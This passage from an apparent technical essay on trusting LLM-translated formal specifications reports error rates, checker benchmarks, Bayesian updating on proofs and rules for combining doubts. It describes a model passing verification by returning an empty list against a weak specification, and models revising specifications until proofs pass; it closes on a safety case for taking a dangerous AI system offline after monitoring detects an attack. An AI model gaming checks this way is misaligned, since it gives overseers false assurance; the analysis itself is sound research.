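Software can't reliably warn the engineer that a requirement falls outside the class. Wang and colleagues' filter for unfamiliar instructions failed in one test, where they set the acceptance threshold on long STL formulas and used it on medium ones. The filter did not flag the medium instructions as unfamiliar, so the joint risk was 0.151 with or without it, above the budget of 0.10.

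The usual reply is that this problem affects every use of statistics on a single case. A doctor who quotes a survival rate also has to choose a class of patients, and usually picks the narrowest one with enough data. An engineer can do better by creating a suitable class. If the plant has several hundred requirements, the engineer can translate them all with the same model and prompt, have people grade a random sample, and use the sample's error rate for the rest.

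Although the classes disagree too much to give a precise figure such as 3%, every rate above is far higher than Rushby's 10⁻⁴. An engineer who used 10⁻⁴ for an unchecked translation would be far too confident, whichever class is right.

### Whether there is anything to be wrong about

Assigning a 5% probability that a formula misstates a requirement assumes that the people who wrote the requirement meant something definite. Perhaps they never considered a night when nobody resets the valve. Then there may be no fact about whether they meant U, which requires that a reset eventually happens, or W, which does not. If there is no such fact, a probability that the formula is wrong on this point is meaningless, and more data would not help.

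In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, 114 instructions have conflicting reference formulas. No translator can match both references, and a check based only on the instruction and the formula cannot determine which reference the graders will use. Greenman and colleagues had the same trouble with the sentence "Blue will turn on", about a light on a panel. They meant that the light is on now or later, but some students wrote a formula that requires it to be off first. The researchers decided that this was a reasonable reading of the question.

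Engineers can often remove the ambiguity by rewording the requirement. In Greenman's first survey with fixed questions, 18 of 285 translations into LTL were correct for an unintended reading. After Greenman's team reworded the questions, this happened in one of 58 answers from researchers and none of 55 from a later group of students. The groups differed, so rewording may not explain the whole drop.

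If an engineer asks the people who wrote the valve's specification what should happen on a night when nobody resets it, they may be deciding for the first time. That doesn't matter much for safety. Littlewood and Rushby judge a system against what its safety case should have required, and the facts about gas leaks determine much of that. A valve that stays shut because nobody resets it is safe, whatever anyone meant by "until".

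Where the ambiguity remains, an engineer can give a range of probabilities. Suppose 90 out of 100 formulas are right on every reasonable reading of their requirements, six are right on only some, and four are wrong on all. The probability that a randomly chosen formula is wrong is 4% if being right on one reasonable reading is enough, and 10% if it has to be right on all of them. A cautious engineer would use 10%. The sceptic is right that no single number is correct here, but the range is still informative.

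### How many translations it would take

Suppose an engineer wants to show that a translator's error rate is below some figure e. If the rate were exactly e, the chance of seeing n translations in a row without an error would be (1 − e)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than e, the engineer needs n to be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e), which is about 3/e.

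| Error rate to rule out | Translations needed if none is wrong | Translations needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

The threshold rule for calibration needed only 9,999 examples for a risk of 10⁻⁴, because it controls an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. Here the engineer wants 95% confidence in the rate of one particular translator.

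Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued similarly in 1993 that nobody could test life-critical software for long enough to demonstrate the very low failure rates it needs. By the formula above, 95% confidence in a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour requires about three billion hours of testing without a failure, three times the 114,000 years mentioned earlier. Grading thirty thousand translations is much less demanding. At ten minutes each, one person could finish in about two and a half working years, and a team in a few months.

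Software tests can often run without people, but an expert must judge each translation, and experts make mistakes. Suppose they reject only one correct formula in 1,000. A perfect translator would then appear to make about 30 errors in 30,000 attempts, ten times the rate the engineer hoped to rule out. The experts could recheck those 30 and correct themselves, but they would have no similar reason to recheck wrong formulas they had approved.

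An engineer might try to estimate a low error rate by measuring the translator and a checker separately. If the translator gets 5% of formulas wrong and the checker misses one wrong formula in 500, the error rate among translations that pass the checker is about 10⁻⁴. A few hundred graded translations would be enough to estimate the 5%, but to show with 95% confidence that the checker misses fewer than one wrong formula in 500, the engineer would need to test it on about 1,500 wrong formulas and have it catch them all.

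A translator that gets 5% of formulas wrong has to produce about 30,000 translations to supply 1,500 mistakes, so the engineer saves nothing unless the mistakes are created deliberately.

### A checker tested on manufactured mistakes

The benchmark for claimcheck, which Amster and Baker built with four colleagues, takes this shortcut. It has 3,234 rows, each pairing an English requirement with a formal statement. Of the formal statements, 362 are contracts in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A contract states what a piece of code requires and guarantees. The rest are theorem statements for the provers Lean (1,296), Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656).

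The mismatched rows are matching pairs with the meaning of one side altered, for example by negating a theorem or changing a number. A checker could score well on these rows just by noticing signs of editing. About a third of the rows therefore contain harmless edits, such as a double negation, and the checker should mark these as faithful.

In claimcheck, one model translates the formal statement back into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares that translation with the requirement. When the first model could see the requirement, the share of mismatches that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

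The table gives the average of the percentage of mismatches a system caught and the percentage of faithful rows it accepted. The hints, which claimcheck's second model also receives, list harmless rewrites and common kinds of error.

| Language | One model sees both texts | The same, with hints | Claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 79.7% | 83.2% | 87.9% |
| Isabelle | 81.5% | 85.3% | 91.3% |
| Rocq | 79.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
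| Dafny | 84.0% | 88.9% | 93.1% |

On Dafny, claimcheck caught 94.5% of the wrong contracts and accepted 91.7% of the faithful ones. Suppose an engineer runs it on 10,000 contracts, of which 2% are wrong:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 189 | 11 | 200 |
| Faithful | 813 | 8,987 | 9,800 |

About 19% of the flagged contracts are wrong, so the engineer will spend most of the review time on false alarms. But only about 0.12% of the passed contracts are wrong, a sixteenth of the original rate.

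The sceptic will point out that the engineer had to assume that 2% of the contracts were wrong. If 25% were wrong, about 2% of those that passed claimcheck would be wrong. The engineer could try to estimate the error rate from the share that claimcheck flags, which is about 10% in the example. But the benchmark has only 180 faithful Dafny contracts, so the false-alarm rate of 8.3% could easily be off by four percentage points in either direction. Allowing for that, a batch with 10% flagged could have an error rate anywhere from zero to about 6%.

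More seriously, manufactured mistakes may be easier to catch than real ones. Negations make up 92% of the mismatches in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq, and Amster and Baker call them the easiest defect in the benchmark to catch. A formula damaged on purpose also doesn't have to be plausible, whereas a translator's mistake is something at least one language model produced as a plausible translation, so another model may well accept it. For example, back-translating the too-strong valve formula would probably produce "until" again.

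The few results on real mistakes are discouraging. Amster and Baker cite an earlier test by the Mathesis developers, who used Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled. Back-translation did worse there than showing a model both texts, scoring 0.65 against 0.85 on a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2's own STL translations, a wrong formula got a worse back-translation score than a right one only 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. These tests used other models and languages, so they don't show how claimcheck would perform on real mistakes in Dafny. But if it caught only half of them, about 1.1% of the passed contracts in the example would be wrong, nine times the figure above.

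Better models will help. One newer model, gemini-3.7-flash, scored between 91.4% and 94.8% on the four languages when simply shown both texts, and a variant of claimcheck added at most four points. This benchmark doesn't measure how much of the improvement carries over to real mistakes. Measuring that would require collecting real mistakes and having people label them.

### How well people read formulas

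Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people can judge a formal specification. They showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with STL constraints on how the blue team could move. Participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied the constraints would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy them. On average they got 45% right, when they would have got about a third right by guessing.

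Participants tended to err towards approval. When a specification guaranteed a win, most of their answers were right, but when it allowed blue to lose, most were wrong. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but the 13 most familiar with them were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Translating the formulas into English made no measurable difference.

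These people were judging whether a specification would achieve a goal, which is harder than comparing a formula with a sentence, and the game was new to all of them. Greenman and colleagues set a task closer to an engineer's, translating LTL formulas into English. Researchers got 15% of their answers wrong, and two groups of students got 23% and 24% wrong. These error rates are about half those for writing formulas, but still very high for anybody labelling a calibration set.

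A bias towards approval is worse than random error because it makes the translator look better than it is. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 translations are wrong and the reviewers approve 40 of the wrong ones. They will report an error rate of about 6% when it is really 10%. Reviewing 30,000 translations would make them very confident in the 6% figure but would not correct the bias.

People do much better when they judge a particular run. Greenman and colleagues also showed the researchers a formula and a short sequence of states and asked whether the sequence satisfied the formula. Only four of the researchers' 116 answers gave evidence of a misconception. Siu and colleagues similarly suggest showing people examples of what a specification allows, and asking them which of several specifications is valid instead of whether a single one is. Asking reviewers about particular runs, such as the one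 in which nobody ever resets the valve, would make labels much more reliable, though an error rate of about 3% among experts is still far above 10⁻⁴.

### Twelve techniques and their counterexamples

Even with good figures for the translator and its checkers, an assessor would still have to combine them with everything else in the safety argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve published techniques for doing this. For nine of them, they constructed an example in which the technique gave an implausible answer. Two of the other three lacked a worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example that they could not adapt. Only two of the twelve had been studied empirically, one in an experiment with 31 master's students and the other in a survey of 21 safety experts.

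A technique by Denney, Pai and Habli is directly relevant to translated formulas. In one example, it calculates confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in the specification and confidence in the proof. With equal weights, very high confidence in the proof and very low confidence in the specification would give medium confidence in the result. That is too high, because a proof of the wrong formula does not show that the computation is correct.

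The clearest counterexample concerns a technique by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng that uses a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities). In their example, the argument for a system's safety is that engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. The assessor is 90% confident that both hazards are gone and 85% confident that the list of hazards is complete. The network then gives 89.460% confidence that the system is safe.

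Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence that the list is complete:

| Confidence that the list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% (original) | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

In the last row, the assessor is almost certain that the engineers have overlooked a hazard, yet remains 86% confident that the system is safe. This happens because of a table inside the network. In that table, an incomplete list is a problem only if someone could have obtained the missing information, and even then the argument's premises have an 80% chance of being adequate. The technique's paper calls these numbers "very arbitrary". If an assessor used the same table for the claim that the valve formula states the requirement, being almost certain that the formula was wrong would barely change the result.

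Bloomfield and Rushby replied in their 2025 report, where they reject the argument in the last row outright, before any calculation. For the other two rows, they multiply confidence in the hazards' elimination by confidence in the list. This gives 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% for the original case and 0.90 × 0.999 = 89.9% for the optimistic one, both of which are sensible. Multiplication would handle the last row well too, giving 0.09%. (Bloomfield and Rushby get 0.009%, because they give the input as 0.01% instead of 0.1%.)

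Bloomfield and Rushby, who use averaging for some arguments, are less persuasive about another objection, which is to averaging itself. If an assessor is 95% confident in one subclaim and 50% confident in another, the average is 72.5%. Splitting the first subclaim into ten, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new information. They call the example contrived and say that arguments usually divide naturally, and that an assessor would have less confidence in each of the ten smaller pieces. A careful assessor may behave that way, but the averaging method doesn't require it.

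For a single translated formula, the reply succeeds. The whole step requires the formula to be correct, so multiplication, not averaging, is the right operation. But Graydon and Holloway's main complaint was about evidence. They want proponents to show that different assessors who apply a technique to the same argument get similar results, that acceptable variations in how people write the argument don't change the answer much, and that systems with higher calculated confidence go on to have fewer accidents. Avoiding a counterexample meets none of these demands, and a product of two guesses can behave sensibly when either guess changes but still be far from the truth.

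### Deciding without a number

Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether to deploy a critical system until strong evidence shows that they work. They don't object to assessing confidence in other ways, and point out that systematic methods for reviewing an argument without numbers already exist.

A sceptic could record which formula the engineers proved for the valve, who compared it with the requirement, which runs they tried and which doubts remain open. The sceptic could also report raw counts, such as "reviewers found three errors in 200 of this plant's formulas", without turning them into a probability for the valve. The plant could also install a mechanical shut-off that doesn't depend on the formula, so the missing probability would matter less.

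The standard reply is that the operator still has to decide whether to switch the system on, and that this decision implies a probability. Suppose another month of review would cost $100,000 and an accident would cost $100 million. For simplicity, suppose too that a wrong formula would certainly cause an accident and that the review would certainly find the mistake. If the operator cares only about expected cost, skipping the review makes sense only if the chance of a wrong formula is below one in 1,000. An operator who skips it but won't give a probability is acting as if the chance were below that figure. Stating the figure would be better, because other people could then challenge it.

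The sceptic can fairly reply that a decision shows what the operator would have to believe for the decision to make sense, but gives no evidence for that belief. Graydon and Holloway consider the argument that assessors must use some technique because they need an answer, and reply that a number of unknown quality may be riskier than a description in words, since readers are likely to trust the number more.

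But the operator needs little precision to make this decision, only enough to tell whether the doubt is above or below one in 1,000. A doubt of 10⁻⁴ leads to the same choice as a doubt of 10⁻⁶, because both are below that threshold. If the best evidence puts the doubt between 0.5% and 5%, the operator can't justify skipping the review, because the whole range is above it.

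## What a successful proof says about the specification

Suppose a translator gets 5% of its formulas wrong, and an engineer has just proved that the valve controller satisfies one of them. The chance that this formula is wrong may not be 5%, because that is the error rate for everything the translator writes, and the proved formulas are not a random sample of its output. If wrong formulas are easier to prove than right ones, more than 5% of the proved formulas will be wrong.

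### Updating on the proof

Let m be the probability, before anyone attempts a proof, that the formula misstates the requirement. Earlier sections called this probability q, but from here on q is the probability that the proof succeeds if the formula is right, and r is the probability that it succeeds if the formula is wrong.

Take 1,000 formulas with m at 5%, so that 50 are wrong and 950 are right. Suppose the engineers prove all 50 wrong ones (r = 1) but only half of the right ones (q = 0.5), because some controllers have faults and the prover sometimes gives up. They end up with 475 right formulas and 50 wrong ones, so about 9.5% of the proved formulas are wrong. In general, the chance that a formula is both wrong and proved is m × r, and the chance that it is both right and proved is (1 − m) × q. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

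P(wrong, given proved) = mr / (mr + (1 − m)q).

With m at 5%, the result depends heavily on the other two numbers:

| q | r | Chance that a proved formula is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

Only the ratio of r to q matters, and the translator's error rate is the right discount only when r and q are equal. The too-weak valve formula, G(alarm → F closed), is easier to prove than the intended one, because every controller that satisfies the intended formula also satisfies the weaker one. The too-strong formula, which uses U, is harder to prove. If a translator's mistakes are mostly too strong, r is below q and a successful proof is evidence that the formula is correct.

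A proof can raise the operator's confidence in the guarantee even when it also raises doubt about the formula. Suppose half of all controllers are safe, whether or not the translator wrote the right formula, and engineers can prove a right formula exactly when the controller is safe. Before the proof, the operator is 50% confident in the guarantee. Of the 525 proved formulas, 475 are right and belong to safe controllers, and about 25 are wrong but also belong to safe controllers, so about 500 of the 525 controllers are safe. The proof therefore raises confidence in the guarantee from 50% to 95%, although doubt about the formula nearly doubles. If only one controller in ten is safe, confidence rises from 10% to 69%, which is a large improvement but still a poor basis for leaving the building.

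### A single attempt at proof

The values of q and r depend on what engineers do when a proof fails. In the simplest workflow, they try the proof once and accept the result.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on r for this workflow. The team, which is not the one behind SCP-NL2TL, collected 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems; 500 of the programs were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three language models read each problem and program and wrote a specification for the program, without being told whether it was correct. The Frama-C verifier then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

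A faulty program can't be verified against a correct specification, so every specification that passes is wrong. The models wrote 1,730 specifications with valid syntax for the faulty programs, and 185 passed. Wang and colleagues classed 74 of these as too weak to rule out the fault. They classed the other 111 as "misled" because they described what the faulty code did instead of what the problem required. Another 368 specifications failed to verify but were also unfaithful to the problem.

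On those counts, 185 of 553 unfaithful specifications passed, so r is about a third for faulty programs. The researchers couldn't classify another 501, all of which failed to verify. If all of those were also unfaithful, r would be about 18%. The classification is rough, since it relied on at most 40 test cases per specification and agreed only moderately with human judgements. Other sets of mistakes can have a much higher r. For example, all of claimcheck's defective contracts verify.

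The same study supports an estimate of doubt about the guarantee that does not rely on the classification. For the correct programs, 277 of 1,500 attempts produced a specification that verified. The other 185 of the study's 462 successful proofs, or 40%, were for programs that give wrong answers. Nearly two thirds of the programs were faulty, far more than most engineers would expect in their own work. With the same pass rates but only 10% of programs faulty, about 4% of successful proofs would be for faulty programs. The chance that the specification is wrong is at least as high as these percentages, since some specifications for correct programs may also have been too weak.

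One of the problems shows why an unfaithful specification can be easier to prove. The task is to count the cells in a diamond that grows by one layer at a time, after n steps. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1, which is correct. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied that expression into the specification, and Frama-C verified it immediately. Given the problem as well, GPT-5.5 defined the diamond layer by layer, as the problem does, and Frama-C couldn't prove that this definition agrees with the program's expression. The copied specification was correct, but one copied from a wrong expression would have passed just as easily.

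A low r can also just mean that the prover is weak. On faulty programs with no branches or loops, 29% of the valid specifications passed, compared with about 1% on faulty programs with nested loops. But Frama-C could prove hardly anything about nested loops, since only 3% of the valid specifications passed even when those programs were correct. A better prover would raise both q and r, so these rates may not last. They may also change because the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning and stronger models have since come out. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models tested, produced the fewest passes on faulty programs, but 27 of those 33 passes were misled.

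### Repairing the system until it passes

Engineers rarely stop at the first failed proof. They fix the controller, give the prover more help and try again. If they persist, and some controller can satisfy the requirement, the chance of proving a correct formula (q) approaches 1. But the chance of proving a wrong formula (r) rises too, because they will also repair the controller until it satisfies that formula, unless no controller can. With a translation error rate (m) of 5%, q at 0.95 and r at 1, the chance that a proved formula is wrong is 5.2%. The translator's error rate is then nearly the right discount to apply to the guarantee, because the proof provides almost no evidence that the formula is correct.

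In this workflow, the formula also influences the system. Engineers repairing a controller to satisfy G(alarm → F closed) will stop once it closes the valve at some point after each alarm. An AI agent may find an even easier way to satisfy a weak specification.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, asked nine language models to write programs and prove that they met formal specifications. The models usually had five attempts at each task, saw the prover's error messages after each failure, and could not change the specification. One specification, from an earlier benchmark, was supposed to require a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It required that a number appear in the result exactly when it appears in the input and occurs once in the result. A model wrote a program that always returns an empty list. No number appears in an empty list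 or occurs once in it, so both sides of the condition are false for every number and the condition holds. The empty list is also sorted, so the proof succeeded.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each programming language and source of tasks. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In one poor translation, a condition on valid input that took several lines in the original had become "true". So roughly a quarter of the inspected specifications were defective even though the proofs had succeeded.

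That is the kind of figure an engineer needs after a proof, though the sample had at most 125 successes and gave small sources as much weight as large ones. There is no matching figure for the tasks that the models failed, so the benchmark may have had that many bad specifications to begin with, or bad ones may have been easier to prove. The second explanation is plausible for Lean, where even the nine models together solved only 27% of the tasks, so q was probably far below 1. In Dafny, the models solved 82% of the tasks, and the only problems the inspection found were redundant proof steps and trivial solutions to weak specifications.

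Repairing only the system at least leaves m unchanged, provided that nobody edits the formula during the repair. In *SWE-Proof*, Claude Opus 4.8 received correct specifications for 500 reported software faults and had to fix each fault and prove the fix. It reworded comments and renamed variables, so it almost never returned a specification word for word. But in each of four runs it dropped at most 15 of the 7,079 clauses, so it wasn't weakening the specifications to make the proofs easier.

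### Letting the specification change too

When a proof fails, engineers can also change the formula. Sometimes they should, for example when the failure shows that the valve formula has a U where it needs a W.

But if the proof failed because the controller violates the requirement, and the engineers change only the formula, then any formula that passes is wrong. Take the 1,000 formulas again, with q at 0.5 and r at 1. The engineers prove 50 wrong formulas and 475 right ones, and fail to prove the other 475 right ones. Suppose they rewrite each of those 475 until it passes. If every failure came from a faulty controller, all 475 rewritten formulas are wrong, and the share of wrong formulas grows from 5% to 53%. If half of the failures happened only because the prover stopped before finding a proof, and the rewrites kept those formulas' meaning, the share still grows to about 29%.

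A language model can rewrite a formula in seconds, so this can happen many times before anyone looks. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent it with a procedure in which a model first works out from the problem alone what the program should do. The model then writes a specification and revises it in response to Frama-C's messages, while a judge model decides when to end the revisions. The judge can end them even if the proof has failed, since a faulty program should fail to meet a correct specification.

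On correct programs, the procedure increased the share of attempts that ended in a verified specification from 18% to 24%. On faulty programs, the share that ended in a faithful specification rose from 25% to 29%. But for GPT-5.5, that share peaked after the first round of revision and then fell. The researchers suggest that further revision may have made its specifications match the faulty code more closely. The numbers of weak and misled specifications did not consistently fall either, so a judge model does not yet seem reliable at detecting when a specification is right and the program is wrong.

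*SWE-Proof* measures more directly what a successful proof shows about a specification written by a model. In the specification-writing test mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 also had to supply a program that verified against each specification, so every specification came with a successful proof, apart from a few empty submissions. In the three verification languages, 46.0%, 60.0% and 61.4% of the specifications survived the adversarial audit. The usual failure, found in 42.5% of all specifications on average, was that the specification described some of the functions involved in the fault correctly but left others unconstrained. A proof can't detect this failure because the omitted functions don't appear in anything the prover has to check.

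The result also varied from one attempt to the next. In four attempts at each of the 500 faults, the model's specification passed the audit every time for 24% of the faults, only some of the time for 49%, and never for 28%. An engineer who keeps the first specification that verifies is therefore relying partly on luck.

The model's repairs did not improve when it proved its work against a specification it had written itself. It wrote the specification, the verified program and the repair, and could revise all three. Between 83.8% and 85.6% of its repairs passed a hidden set of tests, compared with 85.0% when it was simply asked to repair the fault and proved nothing. When it was given correct specifications, between 94.0% and 96.2% passed, so it could make good use of a correct specification.

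Repairs often passed the hidden tests even when their specifications were wrong. Among the repairs whose specifications the auditors rejected, 22% failed, compared with 2% of those whose specifications they accepted. The auditors hadn't seen the repairs or the test results, so their verdicts helped predict which repairs would fail. But a repair that passes may still be flawed. When other auditors looked for inputs on which the plain repairs behaved differently from the reference repairs, the share with no known flaw dropped from 85.0% to 58.2%.

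### Tests that share the mistake

Engineers usually test a system as well as prove properties of it. A test can catch a bad controller that satisfies a wrong formula, but only if the test oracle doesn't contain the same mistake. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much difference a shared mistake makes.

In Littlewood and Wright's Bayesian network, the correctness of the specification affects the system's reliability, the correctness of the test oracle, and whether the proof succeeds. The proof's success also depends on the system, and the test results depend on the system and the oracle. To be cautious, they assume that any system passes verification against a wrong specification, so r is 1, and that any system passes its tests if the oracle is wrong.

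Under the assumption about r, wrong specifications always pass, so a failed proof would show that the specification is right. The too-strong valve formula is a counterexample, because it is wrong and a good controller can still fail it. The assumption is reasonable as a worst case after a successful proof, but engineers shouldn't use it to interpret a failed one.

In Littlewood and Wright's example, an expert is 80% confident that the specification is right. The system has a 50% chance of being perfect if the specification is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. An imperfect system fails on one demand in 1,000 on average, though its actual failure rate could be much higher or lower. An imperfect system never passes verification against a right specification. The proof succeeds, and the system completes 4,602 tests without a failure. The table shows how much doubt remains that the system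 fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The first and last figures in the right-hand column are Littlewood and Wright's, and the others follow from the same inputs.

| When the specification is wrong, the test oracle is | Doubt about the specification | Doubt about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| always right | 15% | 0.00022 |
| right half the time | 25% | 0.055 |
| always wrong | 33% | 0.098 |

Doubt about the claim is more than 400 times higher in the last row than in the first, although the proof, the tests and the expert's initial doubt about the specification are the same. If the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is, the tests don't protect against a wrong specification. Doubt about the specification then rises from 20% to 33%, according to the formula for a successful proof with m = 0.2, q = 0.5 and r = 1.

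If one language model writes both the formulas and the tests, the last row may be close to the truth. A model that overlooks the word "stays" when it writes the valve formula may well overlook it again when it writes the tests. Having someone else write the tests from the original English should help, but with these inputs, doubt about the claim falls below 1% only if the tests are right in at least about 92% of the cases where the formula is wrong.

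Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report adapts this network in an example with invented inputs and with tests but no proof. In the example, the effect of a pass on doubt about the specification depends heavily on how a bad oracle behaves. A bad oracle passes a correct system 50% of the time and an incorrect one 30% of the time. A wrong specification usually makes the oracle bad, so it makes a pass less likely. The inputs imply that the system passes about 97% of the time if the specification is right and 40% if it is wrong, so a pass lowers doubt about the specification from 1% to about 0.4%. If a bad oracle passed everything, as Littlewood and Wright assume, a pass would leave the doubt at 1%.

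The report gives an incorrect system a 33% chance of passing its tests, which is inconsistent with these inputs. An incorrect system passes 5% of the time with a good oracle and 30% with a bad one, so its overall chance of passing can't be more than 30%.

### Results that are too good

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which good news makes an expert less confident. In one, the expert starts 99.6% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The system then passes all 17,921 tests, and the expert's confidence drops to 66.8%.

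If the specification is right, the expert thinks the system is good but almost certainly not perfect, failing on about one demand in 2,500. That would produce about seven failures in 17,921 tests, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1%. A broken oracle that never reports a failure explains a run with no failures much better, so the expert's probability that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%.

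The expert also believes that a wrong oracle usually comes from a wrong specification, so doubt about the specification rises from 0.4% to 33%. The expert expects a system built to a wrong specification to fail on about a third of all demands, so the perfect test record has made a very unreliable system much more plausible.

A successful proof can have the same effect. In another case, the expert is 99.97% confident in the specification but thinks that a system has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing verification against a correct specification. When the proof succeeds, confidence in the specification drops to 77%, because success was so unlikely if the specification was correct. The formula from the start of the section gives this result with m at about 0.03%, q at about 0.1% and r at 1.

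Adding a proof to good test results can also lower confidence. In a third case, an expert starts out 80% confident in the claim. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96%. Both together raise it to only 96.7%, because a wrong specification is much more likely given the proof and the tests than given the tests alone.

Littlewood and Wright searched numerically for cases like these, and they doubt that some of the inputs match any real expert's beliefs. In a more ordinary example, a proof alone and tests alone each left 12% doubt about the claim, and together they left 4.5%. Still, the unusual cases give engineers a practical reason to compare each result with what they expected. If the first proof of a complicated controller succeeds immediately when they thought it would probably fail, they should reread the formula before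 relying on the proof.

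## How doubts about many formulas combine, and which errors matter

A plant's safety case usually depends on many formulas. Suppose the valve belongs to a shutdown system with 40 formulas, each with a 2% chance of misstating its requirement, and the operator needs every one to be right. The chance that at least one is wrong could be from 2% to 80%, depending on how often the errors occur together.

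### Forty formulas

If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 formulas are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so the chance that at least one is wrong is about 55%.

The chance that at least one of the 40 formulas is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, 40 × 2% = 80%, because the sum counts cases where several are wrong more than once. The chance reaches 80% only if no two formulas are ever wrong together. It falls to 2% if the formulas are always either all wrong or all right, and it can't be lower, because each formula alone has a 2% chance of being wrong.

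| How the errors occur | Chance that at least one formula is wrong | Average number wrong when any is |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 80% | 1 |
| Independently | 55% | 1.4 |
| In four independent groups of ten, each all right or all wrong | 8% | 10 |
| Always together | 2% | 40 |

The average is 0.8 wrong formulas in every row. When errors cluster, fewer sets contain wrong formulas, but those that do contain more of them. This helps an operator who needs every formula to be right, but it hurts one who relies on one formula to catch the failure of another, since both may be wrong at once.

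Errors cluster for several reasons. A translator that translates "until" as U in one requirement will probably do so in every requirement that contains the word. If the project's glossary defines *closed* as the command sent to the valve, but the requirement writers meant the valve's measured position, every formula about the valve has the same fault. A misreading of *reset* likewise affects every formula that involves it.

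A model may also repeat a mistake in every attempt, as with the override requirement. Another of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements was that only the user who started a call may talk and the others may only listen. Many of the formulas covered only half of this. On average, 27% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt had succeeded independently at that rate, a model would have had a 79% chance of getting at least one of its five attempts right, but only three of the six models did. Six models are too few to measure the effect. Bayat and colleagues' benchmark has a similar problem because it contains several English versions of each formula. They warn that results for these versions are correlated, so their analysis may understate the uncertainty.

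### Choosing a rule

Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report sets out several rules for combining confidence in subclaims. The table applies five of them to the report's example of three subclaims with confidence c of 90%, 85% and 80%, where doubt d is 1 − c. For each rule, the last column gives a claim about translated formulas that the rule would suit.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Suitable claim |
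|---|---|---|---|
| Product of confidences | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | 61.2% | Every formula is right, and errors are independent |
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), or 0 if that is negative | at least 55% | Every formula is right, and nobody knows how errors are related |
| Product of doubts | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | 99.7% | Independent checks have caught any mistake in one formula |
| Weighted average | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% | The formula for whichever hazard arises next is right |
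| Conditional chain | c₁ × (c₂ given the first) × (c₃ given the first two), with conditional values of 89% and 95% | 76.1% | The glossary is right, the formula is right given the glossary, and the assumptions are right given both |

For the 40 formulas, the product gives 45% confidence in the whole set, and the sum of doubts gives 20%. The weighted average gives 98%. If each formula deals with a separate hazard, this is the chance that the formula for the next hazard is right. An assessor who reported it as confidence in the whole set would greatly overstate that confidence.

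The product of doubts is easy to misuse. If one check catches 95% of wrong formulas and a second, independent check catches 90%, together they miss 5% × 10% = 0.5% of wrong formulas. The rule gives the wrong result if an assessor instead enters confidence in the formula after each check. If the translator is right 95% of the time and both checks are useless, confidence after each check is still 95%, but the rule would cut doubt from 5% to 0.25%. Bloomfield and Rushby also show how much the rule relies on independence. With two subclaims at 49% each, it gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

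Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend combining subclaims by multiplying confidences or adding doubts, but they no longer do so for general use. Both rules lower confidence at each level of an argument, so confidence in the top claim always comes out very low and hardly reflects how the argument works. An argument may have several subclaims because they cover different hazards or because they support the same conclusion in different ways, and both rules treat either case as a list of things that could go wrong.

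That is a good reason to avoid them for a whole safety case, but a weaker one when the claim is that all 40 formulas are right, because a low figure may then be correct. Under either rule, an assessor who wants to be 95% confident in the whole set can accept only about a one-in-800 chance of error in each formula.

Their method can also account for clustered errors by multiplying the combined result by confidence in a sideclaim. Suppose the sideclaim is that the shared glossary is right, with 99% confidence, and each formula is 99% likely to be right if the glossary is. Each formula still has a doubt of about 2%, but confidence in all 40 formulas is 0.99 × 0.99⁴⁰, or about 66%, compared with 45% under full independence. An engineer who confirmed the glossary would remove half the doubt about every formula.

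### An AI safety case under two rules

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines an argument in which the choice of rule made a large difference. The argument is that a company could take a dangerous AI system offline within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. Its three subclaims are that monitoring detects the attack within a day (48% confidence), that staff update the safety case within five days of detection (81%), and that the company removes the system within a day of the safety claim becoming false (56%). These percentages are based on inputs assumed for illustration.

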